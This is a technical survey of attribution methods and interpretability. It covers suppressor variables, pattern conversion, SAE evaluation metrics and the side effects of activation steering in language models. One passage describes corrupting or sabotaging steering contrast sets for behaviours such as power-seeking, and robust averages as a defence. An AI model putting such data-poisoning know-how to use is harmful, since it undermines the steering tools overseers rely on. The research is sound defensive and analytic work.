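Shapley values can also divide the variance a model explains among its inputs. If the analyst refits a linear regression for every subset of inputs, x₁ alone explains 56% of the variance, x₂ (the suppressor) alone explains none, and the two together explain 78%. The suppressor gets half of the 22-point gain, or 11 points. If the analyst instead reuses the full model's weights and multiplies each by that variable's correlation with the target, the suppressor gets zero. Martin and Haufe warn that this zero depends on the example and approximation used.

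A method can avoid the problem only by using the data as well as the model. If a second dataset had independent noises and x₂ equal to −0.63·z plus noise, x₂ would carry information about the target z. With the same noise variances as before, the best weights would again be in the ratio 1 to −1.01. The gradient, the counterfactual and the marginal Shapley values would therefore be identical for the two datasets, although x₂ is a suppressor only in the first.

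### From filter to pattern

The standard remedy for linear models comes from the neuroimaging paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. They distinguish a filter, the weights that best read out a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which the signal appears in the data. To get from one to the other, write each input as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder:

xⱼ = aⱼ·f + remainder

Least squares gives aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f). Because f is the weighted sum of the inputs, its covariance with xⱼ is

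Cov(xⱼ, f) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)·wₖ

This is row j of the data's covariance matrix multiplied by the weights. In the example, the variance of x₁ is 1 from the signal plus 0.8 from the noise, the variance of x₂ is 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.506. With the second weight written more precisely as −1.012,

Cov(x₁, f) = 1.8 − 0.506 × 1.012 = 1.288
Cov(x₂, f) = 0.506 − 0.5 × 1.012 = 0

The variance of f is also 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is exactly how the signal enters the data.

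Wilming and colleagues' printed formula for x₁ leaves out the signal's variance. They give α·s₁²·(1 − c²), or 0.20, where α (about 0.70 here) rescales the weights to length 1. The full data covariance gives α·(1 + s₁²·(1 − c²)), or 0.91. The omission matters most when c is 1. The noise then cancels completely and the classifier is perfect, but the printed formula gives the informative variable a score of zero. The suppressor, x₂, correctly scores zero either way because it contains no signal. The paper's formulas for counterfactuals and integrated gradients also contain slips, but its conclusion that both methods give the suppressor a non-zero score still holds.

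Converting to a pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero only if the model uses it optimally. The cruder classifier uses x₁ alone, but its output still correlates with x₂, so the conversion gives x₂ a score of 0.28 even though x₂ is unrelated to the target. A model that cancels only part of the noise has the same problem to a lesser degree. This makes patterns less reliable for models with heavy weight decay or too little training.

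### Tests on data with known answers

The correct attribution is unknown for real data, so researchers build artificial data for which it is known. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared as blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class covered the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels carried the distractor but no class signal, so they correlated with other inputs but only indirectly linked to the class, with which they had no correlation.

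The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured the probability that each attribution method would score a class-related pixel higher than an unrelated one. Guessing would give 0.5. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Patterns came close to a perfect score, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend them to neural networks. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fell in between. SHAP approximates Shapley values, here in a version that accounts for correlations, and LRP passes scores backwards through a network.

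Some methods gave the distractor-only corner more importance than the lower left corner, which contained signal but no distractor. This makes sense if the scores measure how much the classifier uses each pixel, because the classifier needs the distractor-only pixels to remove the distractor from the corner where it overlaps with the signal.

### Extending the pattern to non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights to convert. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, make the conversion separately around each case. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model near the case, using LIME or something similar. It then takes the training examples, gives more weight to those near the case, and computes how each input varies with the approximation's output. The score is

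aⱼ = local Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (local Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ is the output of the linear approximation and λ is a constant that stabilizes the estimate when there are few nearby examples.

Their small example has three inputs: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁·s₂, and the distractor d has nothing to do with it. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the distractor from both factors. For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ has the largest score of all. But in the linear approximation

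−x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃ = −s₁ + 2·s₂

the distractor cancels. The output has no covariance with x₃, and PatternLocal gives it a score of zero.

The cancellation is exact only if the neighbourhood covers most of the data. If the neighbourhood is very small, the examples in it spread about equally in every direction, so their covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and the conversion returns roughly the original gradient. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, the average score for x₃ was only approximately zero. The analyst has to choose a neighbourhood small enough for the linear approximation to hold and large enough to reveal the correlations.

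Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images that show T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against noise. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring pixels and turns background pixels into suppressors. All the models reached at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods both when the class depended on a combination of the two shapes and when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better, even though they don't use the model. They lost this advantage on a set of 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges.

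The researchers tuned every method's settings to match the known answers on validation images. That makes the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real model has no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training examples near each case, and each input position must mean roughly the same thing across examples. Brain scans meet this second condition better than ordinary photographs, and free text seldom would, because the same position in two documents can hold unrelated words.

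### Removing the correlations first

Suppression depends on correlated inputs, so one could try to prevent it by decorrelating them before training. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that also gives the inputs equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images. They used a linear model and two kinds of neural network, all with at least 80% accuracy.

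Averaged over methods and tasks, the three best transformations made the explanations almost as good as those with uncorrelated backgrounds. All three treat the pixels symmetrically when decorrelating them. The gains were smaller with Cholesky whitening, which works through the pixels in a fixed order, and with partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels cannot predict. The gains also varied a lot between attribution methods.

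In the two-variable example the ranking reversed, and only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. This is because partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.01·x₂, which is already the best score, so the second variable adds nothing. The suppressor is still used, but as part of the first variable. The new second variable, x₂ − 0.28·x₁, has a correlation of −0.47 with the target, so the variable with zero weight is informative.

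The other four transformations turn the covariance matrix into the identity. The filter and the pattern of a linear model are then the same, and a non-zero weight does indicate a link between the transformed variable and the target. But the transformed variable has picked up some of the signal from x₁. Clark and colleagues also note that whitening mixes informative and uninformative components when the data have more underlying sources than input variables. Each point in a heat map of whitened pixels combines many original pixels, even though the heat map may look like a map of the original image.

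### When the score follows the image instead of the model

The methods so far at least respond to what the model has learned. *Feature salience* tested whether what the model has learned is the main influence on heat maps of photographs. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each and three versions of the training data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark correlated with the target. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it could correlate only with the pixels it covered. The third had no watermarks, so the model could not learn anything about them.

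The first kind of model relied on the watermark. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks dogs above cats, was 0.92 on images similar to its training data and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The model trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. For all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, whichever data the model was trained on. The watermark's importance was highest in models trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the model had trained on informative or balanced watermarks explained 2% to 3%.

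The researchers then reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for models trained on watermarks. This is probably because such methods multiply a gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and a baseline, often zero, so pixels with high values get high scores almost automatically. A second study, which brightened or darkened 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, found a similar dependence on brightness for every method but one.

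These results undermine the common practice of diagnosing a shortcut from a heat map, because the attribution methods highlight the watermark both for a model that relies on it and for a model trained without watermarks. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence of a shortcut, and measuring it requires only a test set in which the suspect property is balanced. The results don't show how attributions treat suppressors in particular, because the study did not establish that the balanced model used the watermark to correct the pixels underneath.

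### What "important" should mean

Haufe and colleagues propose that, at minimum, an attribution method should give a non-zero score only to variables that are statistically associated with the target. They argue that the usual reasons for wanting explanations all assume this, whether the aim is to check a model against expert knowledge, find new scientific relationships or decide what to change in the world. By this standard, every method in the table above except the last two gives a false positive.

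In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat a program's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone changed one of them. In their view, a variable deserves credit exactly when the program uses it, regardless of whether the variable is related to anything outside the computer.

The main example Janzing and colleagues use is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where both are 0 or 1 and always equal. Conditional Shapley values give x₂ a score of +¼ or −¼ because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, while marginal Shapley values give it zero. The researchers who introduced SHAP had proposed conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations were the right choice and that attempts to "improve" on them are a mistake.

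Conditional Shapley values fail both standards. They give credit to an input that the model ignores, and in the two-variable example they give −0.42 to an input that is unrelated to the target. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) nevertheless considers both versions useful and uses two applications to argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats this choice as a setting and runs a fairness audit of models built on US census data with each version.

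The association standard also has a weakness, because its definition considers one variable at a time and some variables matter only in combination. When two switches control a staircase light, neither switch's position alone is associated with whether the light is on, so a strict reading of the definition would rule out crediting either. Similarly, in the three-input example for PatternLocal, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the label, yet Gjølbye and colleagues count both as important and only x₃ as a false positive.

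Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, is meant to keep credit for combinations and remove it for suppressors. Like ordinary Shapley values, it scores each variable in the context of the others, but it treats that context as if someone had set it by hand. If an experimenter sets a patient's glucose to 130, the value no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it creates no link between them. Breakfast scores zero, and its help in interpreting the glucose reading is credited to glucose. The staircase switches keep their credit because setting one by hand doesn't stop the other from mattering.

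In a second simulated example, a high body mass index (BMI) was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look protective. Glucose and average blood sugar both depend on BMI and on diabetes, so they act as colliders. The cc-Shapley values linked high BMI to higher risk, as expected.

This approach requires the analyst to know which variables cause which. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables, because it scores each one in every possible context. With 20 variables, each one has 524,288 contexts, and each context requires two fitted models. Images and text pose a more basic problem, since a pixel or word position has no fixed meaning that could appear in a causal diagram.

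Scoring a variable by the model's use of it and scoring it by its association with the target support different conclusions, so for most purposes the two standards don't conflict. A high score for use helps predict how the output will respond when only that input changes, and suggests that deleting the variable will reduce accuracy. An association with the target makes the variable worth investigating as a marker or possible cause, whether or not this model uses it.

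### Advice and audits

Counterfactual advice shows what goes wrong when people confuse the two. The best diabetes model subtracts 0.4 from the glucose reading for every gram of carbohydrate at breakfast. For a patient just over the threshold, the counterfactual "the diagnosis would have been negative if the patient had eaten more" can be true, but only if someone edits the breakfast entry and leaves the glucose reading alone. Actually eating one more gram raises the reading by 0.4, and the model subtracts the same 0.4, so the diagnosis doesn't change, and neither does the disease.

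The problem is harder when the property is a protected attribute. Suppose an employer uses a timed test, x₁, to predict job performance, z, and age, x₂ (on some scale), affects test results but not performance. The best model puts a weight of −1.01 on age, which removes the effect of age on the test, so the model's scores have zero correlation with age. An auditor who sees the weight may still conclude that the model discriminates by age.

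If the employer deletes age from the inputs, the model becomes less accurate and its scores start to correlate with age, just as x₁ alone correlates with x₂. Haufe and colleagues point out that in hiring models generally, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may make the output independent of that attribute.

Whether the model is acceptable depends on the rule applied. A rule against any use of age would forbid giving different scores to two applicants with the same test result but different ages, while a rule against unequal outcomes would favour keeping age in the model. The attribution shows only that the model uses age. To find out why, the auditor has to check whether age is associated with performance in the data and whether the model's scores vary with age, and has to trust that the recorded performance ratings are not biased.

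### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Haufe and colleagues say that example-based explanations share these limitations. One such approach, training-data attribution, scores a training example by estimating how much the model's behaviour would change if it were trained without that example.

An attribution score applies to a whole training example, not to any one of its properties. If the examples that rank highest for a model's refusals are requests that are both dangerous and formal, the ranking doesn't show whether the model learned to refuse because of the danger or the formality. The analyst can compare their scores with those of dangerous but informal requests and formal but harmless ones, if the training data contain enough of each.

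An influential example need not contain the concept. In the diabetes data, the model uses patients without the disease who ate heavy breakfasts to learn how much to subtract for carbohydrates. Leaving these patients out would make its diagnoses worse.

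## Measuring whether two concepts are entangled inside a model

To find out whether a model's representation of one concept can be changed without changing another, an analyst has to change one and measure what else changes. Attribution scores don't provide this information. Much of the work goes into making sure that the examples and measuring tools don't themselves mix up the concepts.

### A procedure

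To find out what a language model's representation of danger is entangled with, an analyst first lists properties that plausibly co-occur with danger, such as formality, length, topic and language. The list should be broad, because later steps can reveal side effects only on the properties it includes.

The analyst then counts how often each property co-occurs with the concept in the available examples. For 1,000 requests, the counts might look like this:

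| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 400 |

A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If danger and formality have a correlation of 0.6 across a set of requests, a "danger" probe could reach 80% accuracy on them by detecting only formality. Steering the model on formality would then change the probe's danger score substantially, so the two concepts would look entangled even if the model kept them completely separate.

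To avoid this, the analyst needs examples in which the concepts vary separately. Keeping 100 requests from each of the four cells gives a set of 400 with no correlation. If the original correlation were 0.9, the two small cells would hold 25 requests each, so a balanced set would have only 100. If the correlation were perfect, those two cells would be empty and the analyst would have to write new requests to fill them. Sometimes even that is impossible, as in the example of an electrical circuit in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026). Voltage always equals current times resistance, so nobody can vary all three freely.

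The next step is to train a probe for each concept on the balanced examples. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these validation probes and train them on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. They had BERT, an early language model, fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ... the door". The verb depends on whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The number of the nearby noun ("keys") doesn't affect the verb, but it can correlate with the subject's number in ordinary text, so they trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two were independent.

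A probe trained on balanced examples can still rely on a suppressor variable, such as x₂ in the two-variable example. Intervening on x₂ alone would then change the probe's output but not the signal. If the model's later layers read the concept in the same way as the probe, the model's behaviour will change too. Otherwise, the apparent side effect exists only in the probe. Checking the model's output text helps distinguish the two cases.

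Finally, the analyst intervenes on each concept in turn and measures all of them, which gives a table with one row per intervention and one column per concept. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions shows how much the measurements would change under any push. Ong, Sim and colleagues built such a table for 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), with random directions as a control.

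### Scores that need no intervention

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers often judge a set of features by how closely their activations match known concepts. The features may come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary.

The most common of these scores is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, the analyst finds the feature most strongly correlated with each concept and averages these correlations over the concepts. Some versions allow each feature to match only one concept. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers in two fields that study how to recover the underlying factors in data, and found that 25 relied on the MCC.

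The MCC can be high for features that mix concepts, if the concepts themselves correlate. Take two concepts a and b with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and suppose the two features are 2a + b and a + 2b. Each feature's correlation with its main concept is

(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

The MCC is 0.89 when the concepts are independent, 0.94 when their correlation ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, even though the features are equally mixed in all three cases. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts becomes complete.

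Chance also inflates the MCC, because with enough features, at least one will correlate with any given concept. For m random features and n examples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that the best match will have a correlation of roughly √(2·ln m / n). With 16,000 features, that is about 0.14 for 1,000 examples and over 0.4 for 100. They recommend also computing every score for a random representation and reporting the two together.

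A related score, R², is the share of a concept's variance that a linear readout of all the features can explain. Both problems affect it much less, but it measures whether the concept can be recovered from all the features together, not whether any single feature isolates it. In the example above, twice the first feature minus the second equals 3a, so R² is 1.

Disentanglement and completeness scores come closer to what the analyst wants. The analyst trains a classifier to predict each concept from the features and records how important each feature is to it. If pⱼ is the share of a feature's importance that goes to concept j, the feature's disentanglement is

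D = 1 + Σ pⱼ·log pⱼ

with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of concepts. D is 1 for a feature that matters to one concept only and 0 for one that matters equally to all. A feature with 90% of its importance for danger and 10% for formality scores 0.53 if these are the only two concepts. It scores 0.77 if the analyst adds two more concepts to which it is irrelevant.

Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's importance across features. If a concept is spread evenly over 10 of 100 features, its completeness is 0.5. Low completeness is a sign of feature splitting, where several features each carry part of a concept.

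In tests on artificial representations, Joshi and colleagues found that disentanglement scores could be too low or too high. When the concepts were correlated, the score fell to near zero for a mixed representation that had lost no information. Adding features raised the score of a fully mixed representation from about 0.42, with 1.5 features per concept, to about 0.80, with ten. An SAE usually has thousands of features, so a high score is weak evidence on its own that the SAE has disentangled the concepts.

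### From a table of effects to a score

Intervention scores are calculated from the table of effects. The numbers below are invented, and each is a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a concept is present to the probability that it is absent.

| Steered concept | Danger | Formality | French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
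| Formality | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Past tense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Selectivity is the size of an intervention's effect on its own concept divided by the total size of its effects on the others. For danger, that is 2.0 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.0. Independence uses the column instead of the row, dividing the size of a concept's response to its own intervention by the total size of its responses to the others. The independence of danger is 2.0 / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 5.0, while that of formality is 1.5 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 1.0. Formality scores lower largely because steering on danger moves it by 0.8, whereas steering on formality moves danger by at most 0.2.

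The selectivity score depends on how many other concepts the analyst counts. Adding six more that each move by 0.1 would cut the selectivity of danger from 2.0 to 1.25, and leaving out formality would raise it to 10. The model and the intervention are the same in each case. Dividing by the average side effect instead of the total doesn't solve the problem, because the score for danger would then start at 6.0 and adding the same six concepts would raise it to 11.25. Scores are comparable only between studies that use the same list of concepts.

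Averaging side effects can also hide the one that matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes targeted probe perturbation, a test that uses four related classes with a probe for each. The tester switches off the SAE features whose removal most harms one probe, then compares that probe's loss of accuracy with the average loss of the other three. If those three lose 0, 0 and 15 points, the average is only 5. Träuble and colleagues found that averaged scores hid an entangled pair in this way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that rankings of steering methods also depend on which measure of side effects is used, so it is best to publish the full table of results.

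Canby and colleagues define selectivity differently. They measure how far an intervention shifts a validation probe's probabilities for each other property, divide by the largest possible shift, subtract the result from 1 and average over the properties. If the probe's probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 90% to 60%, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. They pair this with completeness, here meaning how closely the probe for the intended property matches the intended result. (In other work on probing, "selectivity" means the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on nonsense labels.)

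Stronger interventions tended to be more complete and less selective. On BERT's final layer, the best method changed the subject's number with a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Another method had a completeness of 0.89 and a selectivity of 0.40. A method designed to delete the property had a selectivity of 0.78, but a completeness of only 0.33. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so a selectivity score means little without the size of the intended effect.

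For this reason, Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to newer models, including Llama-3-8B. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating facts about the same entity, also uses two scores. In the version for SAEs described in *SAEBench* (2025), a successful intervention might make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of a "cause" score for the fact that should change and an "isolation" score for the facts that shouldn't. If this is an ordinary average, an intervention with no effect scores about a half. Country and language are directly correlated in the world, so separating them is harder than separating two unrelated properties.

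Two interventions are disjoint if their joint effect on a concept equals the sum of their separate effects. In the table, steering on danger raises formality by 0.8 and steering on formality raises it by 1.5. If doing both raises it by 2.3, the interventions are disjoint, even though steering on danger has a side effect on formality. Disjointness makes the effects of combined interventions predictable, but it is not evidence of selectivity.

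### Four known concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared both kinds of score on the same features. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, so they knew the correct labels for four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
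| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

One sentence, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", is active, present, positive and about science.

The researchers then increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in steps, from none to complete. This made sentiment spuriously correlated with the target of a probe that detects science. Voice and tense stayed uncorrelated with both sentiment and domain. In a further round of experiments, the researchers linked past tense to the passive voice instead. None of these correlations is indirect in the strict sense.

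Only the methods for finding features were trained on the correlated sentences. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen. The methods were linear probes, which learn from the labels, and several kinds of SAE, which learn without labels. A ReLU SAE is the basic design, and a Top-K SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between the activations of paired sentences.

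Probes identified the concepts best, as measured by the MCC, until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores and SpADE's held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The scores of SSAEs stayed about level even at complete correlation, as expected from the theory behind them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right method, an analyst may not need to worry about a concept's correlates unless the correlation is nearly complete.

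The SAEs also had high disentanglement scores, so most features seemed to respond to a single concept. Completeness was low, since a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. Based on these scores, the researchers expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would be because one feature out of ten was too weak to move its own concept.

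To test this, they took the feature that correlated most strongly with each of the 11 values and set it to five times its highest activation in the training sentences. Probes on the model's final layer measured the change in every value's log-odds. Steering moved the intended concept, but also many others. The mean selectivity scores were as follows.

| Method | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
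|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The selectivity score leaves out other values of the steered concept, so its denominator adds up seven to nine side effects, depending on the concept. A selectivity of 0.25 therefore means that the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means it is about 15% as large. The denominator also counts some changes twice, because the log-odds of past tense rise exactly as much as those of present tense fall. A feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the worst method did better.

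Some individual features had much higher selectivity than the mean. The highest was 1.29, for an SSAE feature in Pythia-70M whose combined side effects were smaller than its intended effect.

Disjointness was almost perfect. When the researchers steered on science and positive sentiment together, the sum of the separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the joint effect. This is partly expected, because an SAE turns its features back into activations by adding up one direction per feature. Two interventions therefore always add exactly at the layer where they are made, and can interact only in later layers. Additivity was still not guaranteed, since the ReLU SAEs departed from it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

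### Possible causes of the side effects

High correlational scores did not predict selective steering, and the structure of an SAE suggests one reason. An SAE reads a feature with one set of weights and writes it back with another. The MCC and the disentanglement score evaluate the reading weights, while steering adds the writing direction to the activations. A feature can respond to science alone and still have a writing direction that overlaps with sentiment or tense. Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues repeated the steering with features chosen for their estimated effect on a probe, but the side effects remained.

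The disentanglement scores may also have been too high to begin with, since Joshi and colleagues found that having more features than concepts can inflate them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' original activations also far outnumber the 11 values and did not get high scores.

The correlation in the SAEs' training data had surprisingly little influence. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons, left one almost unchanged and lowered the other. The means have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise. If the correlation had been the main cause of the side effects, selectivity should have fallen in all six. The side effects also appeared at a correlation of only 0.1, and they extended to pairs of concepts the researchers had not correlated.

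A mean score is an insensitive test of this, however. The table of effects has 88 entries for pairs of values from different concepts, and only two of them link science directly to positive sentiment. Those two could have grown considerably without changing the mean much. The heat maps are better evidence because they show each pair separately, and Mueller and colleagues describe the pattern as qualitatively similar at both levels of correlation.

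SAEs may be less able to separate two concepts when the correlation is complete. Steering with SAEs trained on completely correlated data tended to change several aspects of the generated text at once. For example, steering Pythia-70M towards positive sentiment made it write about a high-fidelity material in air conditioning, which is closer to science than to praise. At a correlation of 0.9, the training data still contain sentences with one concept without the other, and these may be enough for an SAE to separate them.

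The experiment is therefore evidence against the feature-finder's training data alone causing the side effects. They may come from correlations in the language models' own training text, from superposition, or from setting a feature to five times its usual maximum. Mueller and colleagues tried smaller settings when they tested disjointness, but the selectivity scores all come from the largest setting.

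Both language models are small, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters, and the generated sentences are far less varied than ordinary text. Four concepts with a few fixed values each are also a narrow sample, and concepts that vary by degree, such as formality, might behave differently. The most important limit for the question of indirect correlations is that the researchers never varied the language models' own training data. Testing whether co-occurrence in that data causes the side effects would require training otherwise identical language models on text with different correlations and steering each in the same way.

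## Finding a direction or feature for one concept

To change one concept in a model, an analyst first needs a direction that represents it. Three common ways to get one are to compute a difference of means from a contrast set, train a probe and use its weights, or pick a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All three can bring in other properties. A difference of means includes any property that is more common in one group of examples than in the other. Probe weights include properties that help cancel noise, even if these have no correlation with the concept. An SAE that is too small mixes in properties that it has no room to represent separately.

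### Difference of means

Take a contrast set for danger in which 80% of the dangerous requests are formal but only 30% of the harmless ones are. As in the earlier example, danger adds a vector d to the activations and formality adds f. If m is the average of everything else, the group averages are

dangerous: m + d + 0.8·f
harmless: m + 0.3·f

and the difference is d + 0.5·f. Steering with this vector adds half of the formality vector along with the whole danger vector, and doubling the strength doubles both. With more properties, the vector is

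v = d + Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)·fⱼ

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of positive and negative examples that have property j. For the analyst's concept, these are all spurious correlations.

The error also depends on the lengths of d and f. If f is three times as long as d and at right angles to it, v has a cosine of 0.83 with formality and 0.55 with danger, so the "danger" vector mainly represents formality.

Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove a systematic imbalance, because the percentages stay the same, but it does reduce imbalances that arise by chance. Suppose 100 properties each occur in half of all texts, and their vectors are as long as d and at right angles to one another. With 50 examples in each group, their chance contributions typically add up to a vector about as long as d itself. With 5,000 examples in each group, it is a tenth as long. *Understanding Unreliability of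 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors computed from small subsets with one computed from 500 samples, and finds that they converge faster for behaviours that are easier to steer. A simpler check is to split the data in half and compare the vectors computed from each half. This won't reveal a systematic imbalance, because it would appear in both halves.

### Three contaminated vectors

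In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) control image generators by adding a vector to the encoded text prompt. If the prompts used to find an age direction contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", adding the resulting vector changes the person's gender as well as their age.

The second property is harder to spot when it is the model's own answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct short logic problems in which a statement either follows from a premise (entailment) or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailment problems right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. The researchers built a vector from the difference between the model's successes and its failures.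 Because the successes were all entailment problems and the failures were almost all contradictions, the vector could represent the answer label just as well as good reasoning.

Steering only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%. When the researchers also steered on problems the model could already solve, accuracy on those problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of the 500. Adding the vector only at the final answer produced the whole improvement on contradictions, and adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" by a constant gave the same accuracies as the vector on all the benchmarks tested.

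As printed, the paper's formula would give a vector pointing towards "entailment", the opposite of the measured effect. The paper also states that no steering strength fixes the failures without harming other answers, but one of its tables shows perfect accuracy on the source benchmark at several lower strengths. The evidence for a label vector is strong at the main setting but unclear at lower strengths.

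Randomized labels can be an unreliable baseline. In one control experiment, Yuan and Vlachos reassigned the success and failure labels at random, and the resulting vector still flipped the model's answers. Random assignment should cancel the label on average, but it always leaves a small remainder, which lies mostly along the direction in which the activations vary most. If that is the label direction, rescaling the vector to a standard length, as Yuan and Vlachos did, restores the label direction to full strength.

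Contamination can also come from faulty or sabotaged data. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, took contrast sets for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, and replaced part of each with examples of another behaviour. If the two behaviours' own vectors are v₁ and v₂ and the replaced share is ε, the new vector is

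(1 − ε)·v₁ + ε·v₂

If two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, replacing 20% of the data tilts the result by 14°, and replacing 40% tilts it by 34°. This fits what the researchers found in three language models, where steering usually worked until 10% to 20% of the data was corrupt. Beyond that, the vector increasingly steered the second behaviour too.

Corruption should have less effect when the two behaviours have similar vectors. For two behaviours whose vectors have a cosine of −0.67, the formula predicts that 40% corruption leaves only a third of the intended push. For a pair with a cosine of 0.80, the same corruption leaves 92%, and the push on the second behaviour rises only from 0.80 to 0.88. The measured changes were also smaller for similar behaviours. Swapping the positive and negative labels on some of the pairs mostly shortened the vector, as expected, so a larger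 steering strength can compensate.

Anderson and colleagues also replaced the ordinary average with a robust one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. One robust estimator prevented most of the damage, though less consistently when the two behaviours had similar vectors. Most of the others they tried did not help. Robust averages are unlikely to solve the formality problem, because formal requests make up most of the dangerous group and so are not outliers.

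### Probe weights

If both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, the weights of the best linear probe are

w = Σ⁻¹·(μ₊ − μ₋)

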